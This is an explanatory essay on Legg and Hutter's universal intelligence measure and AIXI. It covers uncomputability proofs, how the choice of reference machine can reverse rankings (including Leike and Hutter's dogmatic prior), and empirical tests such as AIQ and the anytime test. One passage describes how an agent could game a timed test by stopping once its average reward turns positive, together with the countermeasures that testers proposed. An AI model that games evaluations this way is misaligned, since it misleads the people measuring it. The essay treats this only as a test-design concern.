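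The score is random in the mathematical sense that no program much shorter than *n* bits can print its first *n* binary digits. Given those digits of Υ(π), a program could add up lower bounds for the whole sum until they matched the digits, and the first light-flashing environment still missing would again have a complexity of at least about *n* bits. The digits must therefore contain about *n* bits of information themselves. *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* (2017) credits Chaitin with a closely related result. He considered the probability that a universal machine, fed with coin tosses as its program, stops with an output in some set that a program can list, and found that this number is random too. His sum counts every program for each output, whereas Υ counts only the shortest.

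### What the proof assumes

The proof applies only to computable agents, but Legg and Hutter allow any rule as an agent, and an uncomputable agent can have a computable score. For example, given two computable agents with different scores, a third agent could toss a biased coin before its first move and then imitate one of the two forever. With the right bias, its score is exactly some chosen fraction between the other two scores, and is therefore computable. The bias is then an uncomputable number, so no program could reproduce this agent.

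The proof also needs a program that lists every environment in E. Legg and Hutter state that such a list exists, but no program can produce a complete list of E exactly as they define it. Given any computable list of environments, another program can construct a new environment that differs from the first in cycle 1, from the second in cycle 2, and so on, so it is not on the list.

Hutter's later work with Jan Leike avoids the problem by allowing more environments, including some that may stop partway through and whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below. A program can list every environment in this larger class, and the proof works for a version of Υ that sums over them. For the strict version, the step that puts lower bounds on the rest of the sum fails, and a proof would need a different argument.

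### Lower bounds without a known error

If the class of environments can be listed, a tester with unlimited time can compute lower bounds on any computable agent's score that rise towards the true value. For example, if the shortest program found so far for an environment has 40 bits and the tester then finds a 30-bit one, the weight credited to that environment increases by a factor of 1,024. But the tester can never calculate how far the estimate falls short, because a reliable error bound that shrank towards zero would make Υ computable.

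Some upper bounds are available too, because the weights add up to at most 1. Bédard proves this by giving each program a stretch of the line from 0 to 1. The program 101, for example, gets all the numbers whose binary digits begin 0.101, a stretch of length 1/8. No complete program is the beginning of another, so the stretches never overlap, and their lengths can't add up to more than 1. If an agent is certain to miss at least half the reward in an environment whose weight is at least 0.1, its score is therefore at most 0.95. But no computable series of upper bounds can converge to the true score, since together with the lower bounds it would make Υ computable.

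If one agent's lower bound is 0.3 and another's is 0.2, their ranking may still reverse as the calculation continues. The ranking is settled only if one agent's lower bound exceeds the other's upper bound, or if someone proves it another way, such as by showing that one agent does at least as well in every environment. Practical tests therefore replace K with something computable.

### AIXI is uncomputable for its own reasons

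The claim that Υ is uncomputable often appears alongside the same claim about AIXI, which is a way of acting rather than a number. Legg and Hutter attribute AIXI's uncomputability to K, as they do for Υ. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI is uncomputable for every reference machine, without relying on the particular weights.

No program can compute AIXI's actions. If one could, an environment could run it and give a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, then a reward of 1 in every cycle after the agent first does something else. (Leike and Hutter either discount later rewards or count only a fixed number of cycles, so the total stays finite.) AIXI would receive no reward in this environment, and as it learned to predict the results of its own actions, the future reward it expected would shrink towards zero. But AIXI gives this environment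 some positive weight at the start, and everything it observes fits the environment, so the reward it expects for departing from its course never falls below that weight. Because AIXI maximises expected reward, it would eventually depart from the actions the program computes, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes AIXI's actions.

The proof requires only that the environment has positive weight, so AIXI would remain uncomputable even with computable weights in place of 2^(−K).

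A large enough look-up table can score as close as one likes to the maximum Υ, so AIXI's uncomputability doesn't limit how high computable agents can score. But no single program produces the right table for every number of cycles, and nobody can calculate how close a given agent is to the maximum.

Planning is a separate obstacle that would remain even if all the values of K were known. With four possible actions and ten possible combinations of observation and reward, each cycle multiplies the number of possible futures by 40, so looking 20 cycles ahead means considering about 10^32 of them. Legg and Hutter therefore call the calculation practically infeasible.

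Planning can take a great deal of computation even when the environment is known. Leike and Hutter show that if the environment's probabilities are computable and later rewards are discounted in a computable way, a program can always find an action as close to the best as one likes. There are shortcuts for some kinds of environment, but the general case is hard. They cite a result that even deciding whether some policy exceeds a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete when the agent sees only part of its environment's state. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast method. Planning of this kind makes AIXI hard to run, but a tester can score an existing agent by letting it act, without doing any planning.

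### How far AIXI is from computable

Leike and Hutter use the arithmetical hierarchy to measure how uncomputable AIXI is. The hierarchy classifies problems by how powerful an oracle a computer would need to solve them. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer.

- At level Δ₁, an ordinary program finds the answer and stops.
- At Δ₂, an ordinary program can produce a series of answers that approaches the right one, but it can't tell when it is close. Leike and Hutter call such problems limit computable. A computer with an oracle for the halting problem could solve them outright.
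- At Δ₃, the oracle has to know which programs halt even when those programs can consult a halting oracle themselves. Δ₄ adds one more layer of the same kind.

The score of a computable agent, summed over a class that a program can list, lies between Δ₁ and Δ₂. It is uncomputable, but the approximations approach it from one side only, which is more than Δ₂ requires. AIXI may be considerably worse. Leike and Hutter establish these upper limits for agents that discount rewards over an endless future:

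| Agent | Exactly optimal | Nearly optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, original definition | Δ₄ | Δ₃ |
| AIXI, recursive definition | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| Agent that knows its environment | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |

"Nearly optimal" means that the agent's expected reward is always within some fixed small margin of the best possible. Allowing this margin lowers the level by one because the agent no longer has to identify ties. If two actions have exactly the same expected reward, better estimates can never rule out a very small difference, but an agent that accepts a small loss can pick either one. The margin can shrink towards zero over time, so Leike and Hutter consider it a mild concession.

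The two definitions of AIXI differ because some environments in the class may end. Hutter's original definition counts rewards only in futures that continue forever. Suppose one action pays 1 and ends the environment, while another pays 0.01 and leads to an endless future without reward. An agent using the original definition chooses 0.01. The recursive definition works out the value of each situation from the values of those that can follow it. It counts every reward received, so an agent using it chooses 1. The recursive definition matches the formula for V* given earlier and is also the one *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* prefers. That paper lists AIXI at Δ₃ and its nearly optimal version at Δ₂.

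Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent has to be limit computable, because otherwise no ordinary computer can approximate it and it can't guide practical research. The nearly optimal recursive version of AIXI meets this condition. They state without qualification in their abstract that AIXI is not limit computable, but their proof covers the original definition on a specially constructed reference machine. For an arbitrary reference machine, they prove only that AIXI is uncomputable. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) are more careful in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, saying that exact AIXI "may be as hard as" Δ₃.

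### The comparison with randomness

Some critics think that a definition of intelligence should make intelligence easy to measure. Legg and Hutter reply with the example of randomness. An infinite sequence is Martin-Löf random if it has no significant regularity, or equivalently if no program can compress its beginnings by more than a fixed amount. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice people check for many common ones and conclude that the sequence seems random if they find none.

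Legg and Hutter argue that defining randomness by a fixed set of tests would be worse. Someone could then construct a sequence that has an obvious pattern but passes every test, and it would count as random by definition. They would rather keep the ideal definition and look for better tests.

This is a good answer to the objection that an uncomputable definition must be defective. The warning about fixed tests also applies to intelligence, since a programmer could store the right responses to any finite set of tasks in a table. Testing is also one-sided in both cases. Finding a pattern proves that a string is compressible, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is incompressible. Likewise, good results in more environments raise the lower bound on an agent's Υ, but they can't show that the bound is close to the true score.

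Uncomputability is a much smaller problem for the definition of randomness, though. Almost all infinite sequences are random, so tossing a fair coin forever would produce a random sequence with probability 1, and nobody would have to test it. There is no similar way to obtain an agent whose Υ is known to be close to the maximum. People also usually want to know only whether a sequence is random, whereas Legg and Hutter want a number that puts agents on a single scale.

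According to *Notes on random reals* (2012), the same sequences count as random whichever universal machine of the required kind one uses, but the numerical value of the halting probability, the chance that a program written by coin tosses ever stops, depends on the machine. Υ is also a numerical value, so the result about random sequences does not show that an agent's score would stay the same on another reference machine.

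## Does the ranking depend on an arbitrary choice?

Yes, the ranking depends on the choice of reference machine. The machine determines how long each program is, program lengths determine how much each environment counts, and these weights can decide which of two agents scores higher. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the machine can change the ranking. They also call K an excellent universal measure of complexity because it is nearly independent of the machine, but Υ does not share this independence.

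### Why a few bits matter

The invariance theorem limits how much K can change. Suppose *p* is the shortest program for a string x on machine U, and *q* is a program that makes another machine, U′, imitate U. If U′ reads *q* and then *p*, it prints x. The complexity of x on U′ is therefore at most l(q) bits more than on U. A program that makes U imitate U′ gives a similar limit in the other direction. If *c* is the length of the longer imitation program, then for every x

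|K_U(x) − K_U′(x)| ≤ c

Bédard applies the theorem to Lisp and Python, where *c* is roughly the length of an interpreter for one language written in the other. This constant stops mattering for long enough strings. A *c* of 5,000 bits, for example, is negligible for a string of a trillion random digits.

The theorem covers only universal machines that can imitate another machine by adding a fixed number of bits to each program. Bédard describes a universal machine that can't do this. It accepts only programs written as long rows of 1s, so a program that takes 20 bits on another machine can take about a million.

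K is an exponent in the formula for Υ, so adding a constant to K multiplies the weights, as *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) points out. Five extra bits divide an environment's weight by 32, whether its complexity was ten bits or a million. The reassurance about long strings doesn't apply here, because the weights depend on the difference in bits, not the percentage. If *c* is 5,000, the theorem allows a single weight to change by a factor of 2^5000.

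Much smaller changes can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example of three environments, the generalist beat the specialist by 0.331 to 0.031. Suppose another reference machine gives the same environments complexities of 5, 6 and 1 bits instead of 2, 3 and 5:

| Old complexity | New complexity | New weight | Specialist's value | Generalist's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.9 |
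| 3 bits | 6 bits | 0.015625 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 5 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| **New score** | | | **0.5** | **0.141** |

The specialist now scores more than three times as high as the other agent, although both agents behave as before and no environment's complexity has changed by more than four bits.

Prediction is much less sensitive to the choice of machine. When Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence of 0s and 1s, the number of mistakes is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity. A different machine therefore adds a limited number of mistakes, however long the sequence is, because the method corrects its starting weights with each new digit. The weights in Υ stay fixed. AIXI does update its weights, but an agent that acts can make an irreversible mistake or never try the action that would have proved it wrong. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can have no invariance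 theorem.

### One environment can decide the score

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that the measure can be unbiased only if some constraint limits the choice of machine. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* contains the result as an inequality. For any environment μ and any margin ε, however small, Hibbard proves that some reference machine gives every agent a score of

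V(π, μ)/2 ≤ Υ(π) < V(π, μ)/2 + ε

One way to build such a machine is to let the single digit 0 be a complete program for μ. Every other program begins with a 1 and nine more fixed digits, followed by an ordinary program for the old machine. The weight of μ is then 1/2. Every other environment becomes ten bits more complex, so together they weigh at most 1/1,024. An agent's score is half its value in μ, plus at most 0.001.

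If μ is chess, Deep Blue scores close to one half under the new reference machine. The basic learner, which Legg and Hutter rank above Deep Blue, scores close to zero because it can't play chess. The new machine is still universal, and it can imitate the old one with only ten extra bits.

Even without deliberate rigging, a small part of the infinite sum can dominate. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, objects that an agent's performance in environments with a complexity of up to 100 bits almost completely determines its score, even though almost all environments are more complex. At most 2^100 of the infinitely many environments, or about 10^30, have a complexity of 100 bits or less.

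The figure of 100 bits depends on the machine. If every program had to begin with 100 useless digits, no environment would have complexity of 100 bits or less, although the ranking of agents would stay the same. But the weights add up to at most 1, so for any desired accuracy, some finite set of environments is enough to determine the score. The programs for these environments tend to be short, and a program that lets one ordinary language imitate another could easily be longer than any of them, in which case the invariance theorem barely constrains their weights.

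### How to make AIXI follow a fixed policy

Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that the choice of machine can also ruin AIXI's behaviour. They discount rewards and scale them so that an agent's value is between 0 and 1 at every time step, and they use the larger class of environments, which includes some whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below.

Leike and Hutter start with any policy π that a program can compute, even "do nothing". Let ξ be the mixture of all environments on some ordinary reference machine. They then define a new environment, ν, which behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. Once the agent departs from π, ν gives a reward of 0 forever, an outcome they call hell.

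The next step is to give ν most of the weight:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

This mixture still gives every environment positive weight, so it meets the same formal requirements as the original. On one machine with these weights for ε = 1/1,024, every program that begins with 0 runs ν. If a program begins with 1 and ten more fixed digits, the rest of it runs as it would on the old machine.

Now suppose AIXI uses ξ′ and has followed π so far. Since ν and ξ gave the same probability to everything it has observed, ν still has 1/(1 + ε) of the total weight and ξ has ε/(1 + ε). If AIXI departs from π, its expected reward is 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so the weighted average is less than ε. If it continues to follow π, its expected reward is whatever π would earn under ξ. As long as this is more than ε, following π is the only optimal choice.

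With ε = 0.01, AIXI will keep following a policy that it expects to earn 30% of the possible reward, because it expects less than 1% from anything else. The threat of hell may be false, but AIXI never tests it. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ a dogmatic prior (a prior is a set of starting weights).

A dogmatic AIXI can fail at simple tasks. If π predicts only every third digit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will do the same and get a third of them right, while random guessing gets half. Given a row of slot machines, it can keep playing a poor one forever as long as that machine pays something. Leike and Hutter note that these problems also affect other agents that learn by updating weights on environments.

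One exception is an AIXI that maximizes only the next reward, which succeeds at predicting sequences because a threat about the distant future can't influence it. AIXI agents also learn to act optimally in certain environments where they can always recover from mistakes, provided they look further ahead as they age.

### The highest and lowest scores

Leike and Hutter use the dogmatic prior to show how much a score can change. With a small enough ε, AIXI copies π for any chosen number of cycles. Discounting makes later rewards count for almost nothing, so AIXI's value is nearly the same as π's in every environment.

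Suppose the measure uses one machine and AIXI uses another. Some look-up table scores almost as low as the agent that minimises expected reward. A program can compute this table, so a dogmatic prior can make AIXI copy it. AIXI's score on the first machine can therefore be made arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.

Leike and Hutter get an equally bad score by changing the measure instead of AIXI. They construct an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action earns the maximum reward forever. If this environment has a weight of 0.999, any agent that always starts with AIXI's action, including AIXI itself, scores at most 0.001, and any agent that always starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. The construction also works for Legg and Hutter's original measure, which has no discounting, if the environment gives a single reward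 of 1 instead of rewarding the agent forever.

Any computable policy can also come within ε of the highest score if the machine is chosen to favor it. For example, "do nothing" is nearly the most intelligent policy on a machine whose weights are dogmatic about doing nothing. Its score may still be low in absolute terms, because the dogmatic prior favors it by making every alternative worse. No policy scores exactly 0 or 1, since every machine assigns some weight to an environment that always gives the maximum reward and to another that never gives any.

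### Every agent beats every other agent somewhere

AIXI is Pareto optimal on every machine, but so is every other policy. Leike and Hutter proved this with an environment that gives two agents the same history until they act differently, then rewards only one of them. This environment is computable even if the agent it rewards is not, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action. It also needs only finitely many internal states, so every policy would still be Pareto optimal in the much smaller class of finite-state environments.

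This proof implies that if two agents have different values in even one environment, each does better than the other in some environment. Either agent can therefore rank first, given a reference machine that puts enough weight on an environment where it does better. The order of any two such agents depends on the choice of machine, even if one is AIXI and the other does nothing.

### Proposed remedies

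The simplest remedy is to restrict the machine's size. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting its state-symbol complexity, which is based on how many internal states and tape symbols it uses. Hibbard mentions choosing the universal machine with the fewest states. This criterion depends on conventions about tapes, symbols and how programs are written. A machine with very few states may also read its programs so inefficiently that the invariance theorem fails for it.

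A rigged machine also doesn't have to be much more complicated than an ordinary one. Leike and Hutter calculate how many bits the dogmatic machine and the ordinary machine each need to imitate the other. The dogmatic machine needs only about log₂(1/ε) bits, or ten bits for ε = 1/1,024. In the other direction, most of the bits go to describing the ordinary machine itself and π, and the description of π is very short when π is "do nothing". Leike and Hutter consider requiring short imitation programs in both directions, but someone would still have to choose the machine that the others must be able to imitate with a short program.

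In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find a natural universal machine without choosing one first. He considered a process that moves at random from one universal machine to another, where the chance of each move depends on the length of the shortest program that makes the first imitate the second. If the process ran forever, the share of time spent at each machine could serve as its natural weight. Leike and Hutter call the attempt remarkable but unsuccessful, because no stable set of shares exists.

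Legg and Veness took a more practical approach in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They expected a fairly simple and natural reference machine to give sensible results, and they built a test on BF, a very small programming language. The test behaved as they hoped, and minor changes to the language didn't affect the results qualitatively. BF was the first and only reference machine they tried, so they didn't search for one that worked. But they admit that this is a single data point, and small variations on one language can't show what would happen with a very different one.

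Another option is to count only environments whose complexity is at least some minimum number of bits. This would stop a handful of very short programs from dominating the score, but complexity would still depend on the reference machine. If the minimum is 1,000 bits, a biased machine can give one environment a complexity of exactly 1,000 bits and every other environment at least 1,010. After rescaling, that one environment dominates the score as before. Spreading the weight over many environments might average out the quirks of ordinary machines, but the invariance theorem doesn't imply this. The restriction would also remove the simplest environments, to which Legg and Hutter deliberately gave the most weight.

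Some researchers have looked for a standard that doesn't depend on the machine. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp, which adds deliberate exploration, comes ever closer on average to the best achievable value in every computable environment, whichever machine it uses. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard. To meet it, the agent has to try actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet the standard by walking into a trap, because even a terrible result is optimal once nothing better is possible. In any case, the standard doesn't rank agents on a scale.

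The remaining option is to accept that intelligence, as measured this way, is relative. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, and Michael Timothy Bennett has since used their result against definitions that consider only software. A score can still be meaningful if the tester names the machine in advance, just as the two tables for the specialist and the generalist are both correct. But such scores don't give the absolute scale Legg and Hutter wanted. They claimed their measure was independent of culture and species because all general models of computation are equally powerful. That equivalence determines which environments are computable, but the weight of each environment still depends on the chosen machine.

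Alexander gives a precise version of relativism by treating environments as voters. Each environment votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, regardless of the margin. A mathematical object called an ultrafilter then specifies which sets of environments are large enough to win an election. Each choice of voters and ultrafilter produces a complete and consistent ranking, and Alexander suggests that different choices may measure different kinds of intelligence. He thinks a definition should leave unavoidable arbitrary choices open as parameters. However, nobody can use most of these rankings, because mathematicians have proved that suitable ultrafilters exist but that no one can give an example.

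Recent theoretical work still treats the choice of machine as a convention. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) fixes a universal reference computer for convenience. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in algorithmic information theory usually consider the choice largely insignificant, and they prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine. Numerical probabilities in the field are therefore meaningful only up to a constant factor. This practice works well for theorems about long strings and long-run prediction. But "agent A is more intelligent than agent B" could not be a theorem by the same standard, because the order reverses on some machines.

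### Why the No Free Lunch theorem does not apply

Bruce Edmonds bases his objection on the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved for optimisation algorithms. The theorem depends on giving every problem the same weight, so his objection is unrelated to the choice of machine.

For example, suppose an agent sees two binary digits and has to guess a third. If all eight possible three-digit strings have equal weight, each opening pair is followed by 0 as often as by 1, so every guessing rule is right in exactly four cases. Now suppose 000 and 111 have a weight of 1/4 each, and the other six strings have a weight of 1/12 each. The rule "repeat the last digit" is right for 000, 111, 011 and 100, which together weigh 2/3. The opposite rule scores 1/3.

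Legg and Hutter's measure is like the second case because its weights are unequal, so the theorem gives no reason to think that all agents have the same Υ. Hibbard did prove a No Free Lunch result for a version of the measure based on finite-state machines, which have limited memory. Adding up rewards across environments is therefore not enough by itself to separate good agents from bad ones.

Unequal weights don't guarantee a difference either. Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine on which every agent gets the same score if only the first *m* cycles count. When there are two possible actions, each program on this machine begins with *m* extra binary digits, one for each cycle. If the digit for a cycle is 1, the machine replaces the agent's action with the other one before passing it to the environment. Every sequence of extra digits has the same total weight, so on average the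 environment receives random actions whatever the agent does. Leike and Hutter regard this machine as unnatural because it has no programs of *m* digits or fewer. The effect disappears if the agent's lifetime increases while the machine stays the same.

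## Can the score be estimated for real agents?

Researchers have estimated modified versions of Υ for real agents since 2011. They can't calculate the weights, test an agent in every environment or wait for an endless interaction to finish, so they have to change those parts of the definition.

### Charging for running time

The computer scientist Leonid Levin made complexity computable by counting running time as well as length. His measure, Kt, is

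Kt(x) = min { l(p) + log t(p) : U(p) = x },

where t(p) is the number of steps that p takes to print x, and log is the base-2 logarithm. Doubling the running time costs the same as one extra bit, so the search for the best program eventually ends. Suppose a tester has found a program whose length and log running time add up to 50. A 20-bit program can beat it only by finishing in fewer than 2^30 steps, and a program of 50 bits or more can't beat it at all.

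Using Kt instead of K can change the weights a great deal. Suppose environment A has a 20-bit program that needs 2^30 steps (about a billion) for each response, while environment B has a 25-bit program that needs 2^10. If no other programs do better, A gets 32 times the weight of B under K. Under Kt, the complexities of A and B are 50 and 35, so B gets about 33,000 times the weight of A.

An environment never finishes, so its total running time is infinite. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) therefore counts the longest response time in the first *n* cycles. Without the limit on cycles, an environment that checks whether each cycle's number is prime would be infinitely complex, because the checks take longer and longer. Schaul and colleagues count the expected time for a whole episode, a run of limited length.

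Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior of 2002 is based on a similar idea. It is a set of starting weights that favours environments a computer can simulate quickly over those with the shortest descriptions. An agent that uses these weights can calculate its expected reward to any accuracy in finite time, which AIXI can't do.

Hernández-Orallo had already used Kt in the 1990s to grade the letter series in the C-test, which are like those in IQ tests, by complexity. The series *a, d, g, j* has a complexity of 9 and continues with *m*. The series *a, a, z, c, y, e, x* has a complexity of 12 and continues with *g*, because it interleaves one series that runs backwards through the alphabet with another that skips every second letter. People's C-test results correlated strongly with their results on a conventional IQ test. But calculating Kt can take an enormous amount of computation. According to *An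 Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program for the C-test meant running more than two trillion programs.

### AIQ: environments from random programs

Legg and Veness avoided calculating complexity at all. Their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ, uses randomly written programs as environments. A random process picks the bits of each program, so shorter programs come up more often and the results need no further weighting. The tester can then take a plain average of the agent's results over N sampled programs:

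AIQ(π) = (1/N) Σ V̂(π, pᵢ)

Here V̂ is the total reward the agent collects in one trial with program pᵢ. Every program that produces an environment adds to its weight, whereas Υ counts only the shortest. The tester also learns only the length of one program that produces each environment, not the environment's complexity.

The programs are in BF, a language by Urban Müller with eight symbols. Two move a pointer along a tape, two raise or lower the number under the pointer, two read input and write output, and two mark the start and end of a loop. Legg and Veness added a ninth symbol that writes a random number, so that environments could involve chance. In each cycle, the program can read the agent's latest action and some earlier ones. The first symbol it writes becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the next becomes the observation. A program that copies the latest action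 as both the reward and the observation is a very easy environment, because the agent only has to find the action with the highest number.

Some programs never stop, so Legg and Veness allowed 1,000 computation steps per cycle and discarded any program that needed more. About 90% of programs stayed within the limit, partly because the test ends a cycle as soon as a program tries to write more output than it needs. They also deleted pointless code, such as adding 1 and then subtracting 1, and discarded programs that lacked instructions to read input or write output.

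The first bit of each program determines whether its rewards change sign. Legg and Veness ran every program both ways, so an agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero. They also divided the programs into groups by length and by patterns of symbols, and sampled most heavily from the groups whose results varied most. Programs of ten symbols or fewer made up almost 40% of the original distribution but only about 20% of the programs run in one agent's test. The calculation corrects for this by giving each group its original weight. Sampling this way made the test about four times as efficient.

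### The agents and their order

Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent:

- Random ignores everything it observes.
- Freq tracks the average reward for each action but ignores observations.
- Q(0) is a form of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future reward from each action in each situation.
- Q(λ) also passes credit back to earlier actions.
- HLQ(λ) does the same but adjusts its own learning rate.
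- MC-AIXI approximates AIXI with a limited model of its environment, and plans by simulating randomly chosen futures.

In the main experiment, each symbol on the BF tape had five possible values. Each agent faced 10,000 sampled programs, except MC-AIXI, which needed too much computation. The longest episodes ran for 100,000 cycles. Legg and Veness searched for the settings that gave each agent its best score, then plotted the scores against episode length with error bars of approximately 95% confidence.

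Random scored zero, as expected. At 100,000 cycles the others ranked in the order listed, with MC-AIXI at the top. Shorter episodes lowered the scores because the agents had less time to learn, but only MC-AIXI changed its place in the order. It learned slowly, and attempts to make it equally strong in short episodes failed.

The agents' ranking was also fairly stable when Legg and Veness changed the test. They tried 2, 10 and 20 tape values, larger observations, a different order of reward and observation, and a higher computation limit. More values slowed learning, and a higher limit had no measurable effect. When they varied MC-AIXI itself, more planning consistently raised its score. Giving its model a longer memory seemed to stop helping at a depth of eight, but the error bars were too wide to be sure.

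When Vadinský (2018) repeated the work in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, the scores of Freq and the three Q-learning agents matched the original results well, but MC-AIXI's did not. The order of the simpler agents is therefore better established than the position of the most advanced one. Contrary to the original finding, changing the number of possible actions also had some effect. Vadinský found the test reliable overall but sensitive to its settings, and noted that finding good settings for each agent takes a lot of computation. In *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*, Vadinský (2018) still judged AIQ the most suitable practical test then available.

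In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Zeman (2024) extended AIQ to deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by reward. They compared two such methods, VPG and PPO, with Q-learning. All three reached similar maximum scores with enough training, but their scores differed widely in short runs. VPG and PPO started lower than Q-learning, and PPO learned faster than VPG.

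None of these AIQ studies reports a score for a language model. A language model could take the test by reading observations and rewards as text and replying with an action, but running 10,000 programs for 100,000 cycles each would require a billion decisions. At one decision per second, that would take about 32 years if the trials were not run in parallel. A smaller test would be feasible, but its scores would not be comparable with those from the longest episodes, because episode length affects both the scores and MC-AIXI's rank.

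### A test that adapts to the agent

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe thought that a practical test should depart further from Legg and Hutter's weights. They estimated that environments with a complexity of four bits or less could account for about 95% of the total weight, so a genius who was clumsy at very simple things would score badly. Choosing only complex environments wouldn't fully solve this, because they take longer to learn and many are easy in practice. For example, an agent might reach the intricate part of an environment only through one particular sequence of *n* two-way choices, which a random agent would make on average once in 2ⁿ attempts.

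Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also wanted to exclude environments that reveal nothing about an agent, such as one that always gives the same reward. They require that an agent can always affect its reward within a fixed number of actions, even after an irreversible mistake. Ordinary draughts fails this condition because some positions are lost whatever the player does, but it would pass if losing later earned more points than losing sooner. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and a random agent must average zero.

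Their anytime test can stop at any moment and give a score, which becomes more reliable as the test continues. It starts with a complexity level of 1 and a time limit of one microsecond, and then repeats these steps:

1. Choose an unused environment at the current complexity level. If none remain, raise the level by 1.
2. Let the agent act until the time limit, and record its average reward, *r*.
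3. Multiply the complexity level by 1 + r/2.
4. Increase the time limit by half.

The final score is the average of all the recorded rewards. An agent that earns 0.5 at level 8 moves up to level 10, while one that earns −0.5 drops to level 6. An agent that keeps earning positive rewards therefore faces increasingly complex environments. After 35 increases, about three seconds into the test, the time limit exceeds one second, so a person soon gets enough time to act.

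Measuring agents in physical time gives them new ways to cheat. An agent could act once at random, stop if the reward was positive, and otherwise continue until its average rose above zero. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore count fewer of the past rewards the longer an agent waits after its last action. Schaul and colleagues suggest letting an agent practise for as long as it likes within a time budget, then switch permanently to an evaluation phase. Only rewards from the second phase count, so exploring during practice uses time but doesn't lower the agent's score.

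The anytime test gives equal weight to every environment the agent faces, and two agents may face different environments. It is therefore not an approximation of Υ in the ordinary sense. More testing would make the result more reliable but would not necessarily bring it closer to Υ.

### Twenty people and a Q-learning program

A universal test should put humans and machines on the same scale. One condition for success in Insa Cabrera's master's thesis, *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), is that the difference between their scores should match the real difference in intelligence. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues checked this in *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), using a simplified version of the test that did not adapt to the agent.

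The subjects moved among cells connected by a fixed set of actions. Two other characters, Good and Evil, moved among the same cells in repeating patterns and left behind positive and negative rewards, respectively. The subjects could see every cell but had to work out which character was which. The screen for humans showed both characters as neutral symbols, since a skull for Evil would have given people a clue that the program lacked. The test had seven exercises, with three to nine cells and 20 to 80 steps each, and 350 steps in total.

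The human subjects were 20 doctoral students, researchers and teachers at a university department. On the same 20 tests, Q-learning averaged 0.259 (standard deviation 0.122) and the people averaged 0.237 (standard deviation 0.150). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.506).

The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.09 for Q-learning's lead over people. A large human advantage on these exercises is therefore unlikely, though a sample of 20 people can't show that people and Q-learning perform equally well.

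Insa-Cabrera and colleagues estimated the complexity of each exercise by compressing the pattern that Good and Evil followed. Rewards tended to be lower on more complex exercises, with a correlation of −0.44 for Q-learning and −0.26 for people. This roughly matches the theory's prediction, but the test still failed to distinguish people from Q-learning, which the test's designers did not consider very intelligent.

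Some of the conditions favoured Q-learning. The experimenters had tried 400 combinations of settings, with 1,000 practice sessions for each, on environments of the same kind, and chosen from among them. People, however, could carry what they learned from one exercise to the next. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues doubted that longer or more complex exercises would help people, who already found some of the patterns very difficult. They concluded that the test was not general enough, mainly because of the choice of environments. Weights that favour short programs produce simple patterns, which give agents little chance to use social skills or build on earlier knowledge. Legg and Veness similarly suspected that randomly generated patterns suit algorithms better than people.

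This result is stronger evidence against the test's universality than against Υ, because Good and Evil never reacted to the subject and the environments did not come from a universal programming language. But the designers' explanation also applies to Υ, because Υ too gives short programs most of the weight. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo turned to environments where several learning agents cooperated or competed, as a step towards tests of social intelligence (*On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, 2012).

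### From a sample to Υ

An estimate from random programs can be accurate for the distribution they are drawn from. If each trial's result is the average reward per cycle, which lies between −100 and 100, a simple random sample of 10,000 trials has a 95% margin of error of at most about two points. This holds even though there are infinitely many programs, because the sample can include enough of the long ones to estimate their average effect.

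The error bars don't account for the programs that AIQ discarded for exceeding the time limit, which were about a tenth of the total. Some of these would never have produced an output, so they define no environment, but others may have been slow environments that count towards Υ. If all of them were slow environments and carried a tenth of the weight, including them could reverse a lead of up to about 22 points. Legg and Veness saw no measurable change when they raised the limit, which suggests that the real effect is much smaller, though no finite limit can rule out the worst case.

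AIQ also measures something different from Υ even in the environments it keeps. It weights reward equally in every cycle of a fixed-length episode, whereas the total reward in Υ's environments cannot exceed 1. Equal weighting over a long episode helps a slow learner. MC-AIXI's lead at 100,000 cycles therefore doesn't show that it would lead under Υ, even with BF as the reference machine.

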